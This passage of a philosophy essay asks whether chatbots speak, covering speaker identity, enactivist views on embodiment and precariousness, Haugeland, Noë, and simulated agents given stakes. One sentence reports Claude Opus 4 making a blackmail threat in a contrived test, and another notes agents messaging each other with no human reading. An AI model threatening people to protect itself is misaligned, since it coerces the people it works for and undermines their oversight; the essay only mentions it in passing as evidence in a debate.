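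Beckmann and Butlin discuss a similar case, in which two users give Aura conflicting news and it believes both. They compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of what she has experienced. That may explain Aura's conflicting beliefs, but Anna and Ben didn't tell the chatbot anything about Vikings. Its answers differed because of the wording of the question or a random draw. If a person's answer changed for such reasons, we would conclude that she had no settled opinion, and we should probably conclude the same about the character.

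For particular statements, the conversation seems a better candidate for the speaker than a character spread over many chats. If Anna objects to a claim, the chatbot can withdraw it in her conversation, but Ben's chat has no record of it. The character still helps explain why the chatbot is polite to both of them and would probably give them the same advice about a leaking tap.

### Press officers and companies

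People also say words that aren't simply their own. The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished the person who produces the sounds, the person who chose the words, and the person whose position the words express. When a press officer reads out a minister's statement, she produces the sounds, a colleague may have chosen the words, and the position is the minister's. In conversation, one person usually fills all three roles.

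In a chatbot, the hardware produces the text and the network, running on a particular conversation, selects the words. Often those words express no one's position. If two press officers gave journalists opposite answers about a new tax, the ministry would have contradicted itself, although neither officer had. The ministry has a position on the tax, or at least a procedure for reaching one, but OpenAI has no position on Viking helmets for its chatbot's answers to misstate.

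A company can speak through a machine when it has decided what the machine's messages are for. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the example of automated messages that Bank of America sends to different customers called Samuel. Each message refers to the right Samuel even if nobody at the bank is thinking of him, because the bank and its customers share a standing intention that it should. If two such messages gave the same Samuel different balances, the bank would have contradicted itself. A chatbot that a company uses to explain its own fares, as Air Canada did, is closer to this case than one that answers questions about Vikings.

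### Why nobody asks this about calculators

We could list the same candidates for a calculator: the design, the device in someone's hand, a single calculation or the brand. Nobody bothers to choose among them, because the choice would make no difference. Two working calculators of the same design show the same result for the same keys, whoever presses them and whatever the calculators were used for before. If one shows 95 for 36 + 59 and the other shows 31, the second one is broken.

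Two calculators can give different answers without either being faulty. For 2 + 3 × 4, a simple calculator may show 20, because it adds before it multiplies, while a scientific one shows 14. They follow different conventions about the order of operations, which we can look up in their manuals, so we don't wonder which of them is lying or has changed its mind.

With a language model, the candidates for the speaker are different things, because the output depends on the conversation, the character and sometimes a random draw. This distinguishes a language model from a calculator, but it isn't evidence that the model speaks. An online shopping cart doesn't speak, even though the program, the servers and the customer's cart are also three different things.

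## Whether speech needs a living body with something at stake

Every speaker we are sure of is alive. The friend who typed "Paris" gets hungry and tired, and she would be embarrassed to be wrong. The weights, the conversation or the character could each count as the speaker in a chatbot, but none of them needs food to survive. On the enactive view, language models don't speak because language is something living bodies do with one another, and a system with nothing to lose can't take part in it.

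### From hunger to conversation

Ezequiel Di Paolo, Elena Cuffari and Hanne De Jaegher develop the view in *Linguistic Bodies* (2018), beginning with a feature of life much more basic than language. A living body constantly wears out and survives only by feeding and repairing itself, a condition enactivists call precariousness. Because of this condition, sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it, whereas nothing is good or bad for a stone. Swimming towards the sugar also uses energy, so dealing with one problem creates another.

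Animals with more complicated bodies acquire skills, which can go well or badly whether or not the animal's bodily needs are met. A cat can botch a jump even when it isn't hungry. People also run into trouble when they act together, because what each person wants to do may not fit what they are doing jointly. These levels influence one another. As Birhane and McGann (2024) point out in *Large Models of What?*, hunger shapes how societies organise meals, and customs about meals affect people's hunger and nutrition.

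On the enactive account, speech is a way of handling tension between people. Suppose a man and a woman are carrying a sofa downstairs and he is going too fast. She says "Wait". This eases the tension between his pace and hers but creates a new one, because he doesn't know whether she is tired or has seen something in the way. So he asks, and the conversation continues. An utterance is always incomplete on this account, because it needs someone to respond to it and it never settles everything.

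The stakes can be small. Two people chatting about the weather risk only an awkward silence. But enactivists think that people can mind the silence only because things matter to them, and that things matter to them because they have bodies to keep alive. The link between caring and having a body is the most doubtful step in the account. Caring probably began in creatures that needed food, but it doesn't follow that nothing else could care.

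### Two assumptions and three missing features

Birhane and McGann think grand claims about language models rest on two assumptions. One is that a language is a complete and stable thing, which a model could in principle capture. The other is that data can contain everything essential about it. They reject both and compare language to a river, since buckets of water taken from a river aren't a river, however many there are.

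Birhane and McGann are clearly right that text leaves a lot out, such as gestures, hesitations and the tone that makes a remark sarcastic. But someone who thinks that models speak needn't accept either assumption. No child hears all of English and no adult knows all of it, yet both speak it. An incomplete sample can be enough to learn from, so the argument that models don't speak has to rest on the three features that Birhane and McGann say models lack.

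The first is *embodiment*. When words fail, the people with the sofa can point at the banister. A model trained on text has no shared experience to fall back on, which is a version of the grounding problem. Birhane and McGann compare using a chatbot to playing a video game like Minecraft, which generates new landscape as the player walks. The player never reaches the edge of the world, but objects blur up close because there is no more detail to see. They think something similar happens when a user presses a model for specifics and it makes them up.

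People also steer a conversation together, which Birhane and McGann call *participation*. They cite a 2015 study by Mark Dingemanse and colleagues, who found that in ordinary conversation someone asks for clarification every 84 seconds on average. To ask, people have to notice that the conversation is going wrong and want to fix it.

Finally, models lack *precariousness*. Birhane and McGann say that ChatGPT risks nothing when it produces text, and that any values in the exchange belong to the user and to the people and companies behind the system. Butlin and Viebahn make a narrower version of this point when they require an asserter to have interests.

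### Leg booty

Social media platforms automatically filter posts that contain certain words. People who want to discuss suicide, sex or their own lives have responded with "algospeak", in which "dead" becomes "unalive", sex workers become "accountants" and "LGBT+" becomes "leg booty". Birhane and McGann think algospeak shows all three features. People invent the words because they badly want to keep talking, and others understand them because they share the experiences the words are about.

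Language models can also swap words if a prompt leads them to. Birhane and McGann think it much less likely that a model would do this spontaneously to keep a conversation going. They argue that if models felt any such pressure, we would probably already see them steering conversations towards what they "want" to talk about.

Some evidence of this sort has appeared since. Claude Opus 4's blackmail threat looks like pressure of some kind, though the test was contrived. GPT-4 coined the name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, but only because a prompt asked for a new name. Neither is much like algospeak, where a community adopts a word because it needs one. For a closer test, researchers could give a group of software agents a shared task and a channel that blocked some of the words they needed, without suggesting that they get round the filter. They could then see whether one agent coined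 a substitute and the others picked it up.

A positive result might not change Birhane and McGann's minds. They allow that engineers may one day build artificial linguistic agents, but they say that fluent text can't be evidence that this has happened. That position is consistent, but it means they can't rely heavily on the fact that models *don't* produce algospeak. If producing it wouldn't show that a model had something at stake, failing to produce it is weak evidence that the model doesn't.

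### What was wrong with ChatGPT in April 2023

Birhane and McGann reproduce a conversation Birhane had with ChatGPT on 19 April 2023. Its replies repeated sexist assumptions, and they didn't improve when she returned to earlier prompts after clarifying them. Birhane and McGann conclude that the model was responding to one prompt after another rather than taking part in a conversation with a direction of its own. They also cite a study from the same year in which over 90% of 1,008 jokes by ChatGPT were the same 25.

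Some of these problems outlasted that version, since Laban and colleagues still found models losing track of tasks spread over several messages in 2025. But developers have changed their models a great deal since 2023, and a model that loses the thread may only need better training. The complaints need sorting:

| Complaint | Could better engineering remove it? |
|---|---|
| It loses the thread of a conversation | Yes, at least in principle |
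| It seldom asks for clarification | Yes, since training can reward asking |
| It doesn't register tone of voice | Yes, and some later models take in sound directly |
| It learned from a fixed record of other people's conversations | In part, since developers can add new conversations, but enactivists deny that learning from a record is the same as taking part |
| It has nothing at stake | Not by making it better at conversation |

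Only the last complaint and part of the one before it are points of principle, and they don't depend on the others. A man with severe amnesia may forget what a conversation is about every few minutes, but he still speaks and has plenty at stake. A model could follow a conversation for a week without a mistake and have no more at stake than it had in 2023. The sample from April 2023 therefore supports the enactive argument less than it seems to, and later improvements don't refute that argument.

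### Not giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland reached a similar conclusion by thinking about what it takes to understand a story. Lancaster University's lecture notes *The Prospects for AI* give his best-known remark on the subject as "computers don't give a damn". The notes explain that computers have no sense of self that an experience could enlarge or diminish. Someone who hears about a friend's humiliation understands it partly because she could be humiliated too.

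The notes also contain an easier puzzle: "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." People know at once that "it" is the raincoat. Getting a machine to find the relevant fact in such cases once seemed almost hopeless, but *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) reports that researchers have declared a well-known test of such common sense obsolete. So a system can work out what a pronoun refers to whether or not it cares about anything. Haugeland's defenders can say that this isn't yet understanding, but they then need another way to tell whether a system understands.

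He set out a deeper argument in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis. He argued that a thought can be about something only if it can be wrong about it, in a way that depends on the thing itself. Scientists find out they are wrong when their observations conflict with their theories, so they have to give a damn about such conflicts and sometimes even be prepared to give up the whole theory. Haugeland concluded that thought with a meaning of its own requires people who take responsibility for getting things right, and he was confident that computers can't do this. He said that a person can refuse a rule she has been given, but a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program.

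That contrast is less sharp if we compare the person with the assistant rather than with the chip, because assistants refuse some instructions. Haugeland would say that they do so only because of their training, but people also have to learn what to refuse.

A software-writing agent responds to a failed test by looking for the fault elsewhere, much as Haugeland's scientist responds to a conflict. It is much harder to say whether the agent must also *mind* the conflict, because we don't know what minding would add to what it does. If minding would add a feeling, the argument depends on consciousness, but if it would add persistence and a willingness to drop a favourite theory, researchers can test for it.

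In *Rage against the machine*, Noë goes further and claims that computers don't do anything, not even compute. He says people use computers to do things, as they use pencils. He argues that human activity always involves resistance. A pianist has to fight the instrument to make music, and a speaker can always be asked "What do you mean?" or "How can you say that?". By arguing about words, people change the language as they use it. According to Noë, machines have no concerns of their own and invent no new games or language.

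In a 2024 comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, Siddharth Muthukrishnan reconstructs Noë's argument as resting on the premise that nothing thinks or does anything unless its actions are bound up with reflection on why and how to act. He objects that much of what people do would then not count as doing anything. A woman who says "Bless you" when someone sneezes isn't reflecting on why or how to say it. Noë partly guards against this objection by saying that human activity is always *potentially* a site of conflict, since somebody could ask her why she said it. But people can also challenge a chatbot's words, and it will defend or change them. To exclude the chatbot, Noë has to rely on the claim that it has no concerns, which makes his argument depend on Haugeland's.

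Noë also objects to testing machines by typed messages, because he thinks real speech is "breathy, hot movement" and text hides this. But speaking in the sense that matters here can't require breath or movement of that kind, because the friend told someone the capital of France by typing one word.

### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros are more precise about what a model lacks. They ask whether language models are autonomous agents and apply three conditions:

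- An agent's own activity must produce and maintain it.
- It must generate its own norms or goals.
- It must be the source of its interaction with its surroundings, and sustain that interaction.

They conclude that models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. A conversation doesn't keep the network running or even directly affect it, and engineers chose the goals of its training. They call a chatbot a talking automaton, or a "library-that-talks", whose text is structured like purposeful speech but doesn't express anyone's purpose.

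The first condition, that a system keep rebuilding itself, is the hardest for a language model to meet, because nothing in a model does this. People with heart pumps depend on machines and other people, but their cells still rebuild themselves. The second condition, that a system have its own goals, is open to the objection that people didn't choose all their goals either, so a goal's origin can't settle whether it now works as the system's own. Models have changed most on the third condition, that a system start its own actions, since an agent that runs for days can act without waiting for a message.

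Despite their verdict, Barandiaran and Almendros think chatbots are important. They criticise people who dismiss language models as mere statistics, because this hides how much models can change what people do. A hammer helps someone carry out an intention she already has, whereas a model that finishes her sentences can help produce the intention. They call the result *midtended* agency. If she writes a letter this way, she may not be able to tell which of its ideas she had before she started.

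Mollema (2024), in *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User With Calvino's Literature Machine*, looks for a middle position. Mollema holds that models are language users in Wittgenstein's sense, because they can make moves in the activities in which people use words, but that we shouldn't say they feel or think until they also maintain themselves as living things do. We could then say that a chatbot answered a question without crediting it with a mind. But Mollema also holds that any meaningful use of language presupposes self-maintenance, which would mean that models aren't language users after all.

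### Who does the work in a conversation with a chatbot

Enactivists need to explain why talking with a chatbot feels like a conversation. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, argue that the human supplies the meaning for both sides. When two people talk, each has her own way of carrying on, and the conversation affects them both. A friend who keeps hearing about the same problem gets tired or worried, or tries to suggest another way of looking at it. A chatbot can keep the same tone indefinitely. Cuffari and colleagues call the user's part in a chatbot conversation *susceptive sense-making*; "susceptive" comes from a Latin word for taking something up from below.

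They suggest that less friction from a chatbot means more work for the user, even though people turn to chatbots to save work. In one study they cite, ChatGPT 3.5 didn't check what the other person meant or follow up as expert human listeners did. In another, Rasenberg and colleagues (2026) found that when early users wrote something like "I will give you the necessary files", ChatGPT would produce a long answer before they had given it any. Users learned to prevent this.

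These studies show that users did a lot of repair work, but they used early versions of ChatGPT, and training can correct faults like rushing ahead. Uneven work also doesn't show that one side contributes nothing. Parents do most of the work in talking to a toddler, as Cuffari and colleagues acknowledge. They treat the chatbot differently on the grounds that it isn't autonomous, a claim they take from Barandiaran and Almendros's analysis, not from the studies. They also say that these exchanges don't take place without a human user. In 2026, however, investigators found that software agents had messaged one another at length with no human reader, so an exchange can continue without a person.

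Cuffari and colleagues are more persuasive about how chatbots affect users. In *Linguistic Bodies*, people *incarnate* one another's ways of talking when, for example, they use a colleague's pet phrase and feel that they are imitating her. They *incorporate* the phrase when it has become their own. Cuffari and colleagues think users do both with chatbots, whose phrases originally came from people. This can happen whether or not the chatbot speaks, since people also pick up phrases from books.

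### Is life part of the definition?

Cappelen and Dever don't accept that a speaker needs a body. When someone proposes a requirement that language models fail, they tend to ask whether every human speaker meets it. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, for example, dictated a book by blinking his left eye after a stroke left him almost completely paralysed. His case is a good reply to anyone who thinks speech requires gestures or skilled movement. It doesn't count against the claim about precariousness, because Bauby was alive and very ill.

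Their view also suggests a reply on that point. They hold that ChatGPT has goals. On one common theory of wellbeing, things go well for someone to the extent that she gets what she wants. If ChatGPT wants anything, then things can go well or badly for it, even if it isn't alive and doesn't feel anything. But a thermostat has a goal in a thin sense, and a cold room isn't bad for the thermostat. So the reply works only if a model's goals amount to real desires, and the evidence for stable desires in language models is unsettled.

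Another worry is that enactivists settle the question by definition. If a linguistic act just *is* a way for precarious bodies to manage the tensions between them, then language models don't perform any, and no experiment could show otherwise. Birhane and McGann say that we can learn nothing important from an Airbus about how hummingbirds fly. Even if that is so, an Airbus does fly. If we defined flying as what birds do with their wings, we would have to say that an Airbus doesn't fly, but we would have learned nothing about aircraft.

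Enactivists can answer that they are offering a theory, not a definition, and that it explains things other accounts of language tend to ignore, such as why people ask for clarification so often and why infants learn to talk through games with their parents. The theory does explain these things well, but they concern how *people* come to speak and why they bother. Enactivists need a further argument to show that nothing could speak without a life to maintain.

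Stories suggest that our ordinary idea of speech doesn't require a speaker who can die. The Greek gods are immortal, and nobody finds it odd that they talk. They do care, however, about their favourites, their quarrels and their reputations. If Zeus cared about nothing, it would be harder to understand what he was doing when he threatened someone. Perhaps speech requires that something matter to the speaker, and the need to stay alive is just the most common reason that things matter.

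### An agent that can run out of health

If models lack stakes, engineers could try to supply them. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) turned Birhane and McGann's three features into conditions for artificial systems and built a simulated agent to meet them. The agent starts with 350 health points, which can only decrease, and dies permanently when they reach zero.

In each encounter, a scripted partner asks the agent a question, either politely or in a businesslike way. The agent can answer and appeal for protection, answer and propose an exchange, refuse but appeal anyway, or refuse in silence. If the partner protects it, it avoids the damage from ageing in that round. The agent estimates the chance of protection from its past encounters and chooses by this rule:

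value of an action = P(protected) × expected remaining life if protected + P(unprotected) × expected remaining life if unprotected

At full health, an agent that stays silent loses about 4 points, all from ageing. Answering takes 1.75 points, plus about 4 more if the partner doesn't protect the agent. So answering is better than silence only if the chance of protection is above roughly 1.75/4, or 44%.

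Some agents learned from partners who tended to reward appeals after polite questions and offers of exchange after businesslike ones. Others learned from partners who tended to do the reverse. After 60 encounters, the two groups had opposite habits, which they applied to new questions from strangers. Agents that used what they had learned about styles and partners then survived about 1.4 to 1.6 rounds longer than when they pooled all their experience, a gain of 5% to 6%. Their health also affected their choices, but only slightly.

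Chen and Chen also restored some agents' health after every round. These agents' words still influenced their partners but no longer affected the health the agents started the next round with. Chen and Chen take this to show what precariousness contributes, but the result was almost inevitable, because restoring an agent's health removes any earlier effect on it.

Strangely, this definition gives the agent linguistic agency but denies it to an ordinary chatbot. The agent chooses among four moves, and a program turns its choice into fixed text. It couldn't tell anyone the capital of France unless somebody had already written the answer into that text. It resembles a Tamagotchi, the 1990s electronic pet that beeped for food and died if neglected, except that the agent learns which messages work on which people.

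An enactivist can object that this agent isn't really precarious, because its health is a number that a program lowers, and the computer would run just as well if the number went up. Chen and Chen acknowledge this limit and describe a system that produces and maintains itself as a stronger case. They also note that enactivists don't all agree, since Froese argues that the most advanced language models do make sense of things in a non-biological way.

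Their survey of existing systems raises the same difficulty for language models. It counts six systems as linguistic agents, including a 2025 simulation by Mohamadi and Yavari in which four agents run by language models negotiate over electricity. Each agent's supply falls every turn, and an agent that reaches zero shuts down permanently. But only the character in the game shuts down, and the network behind it can go on answering other people's questions. If stakes of this sort were enough for speech, a developer could turn a chatbot into a speaker by adding a falling battery level to its prompt.
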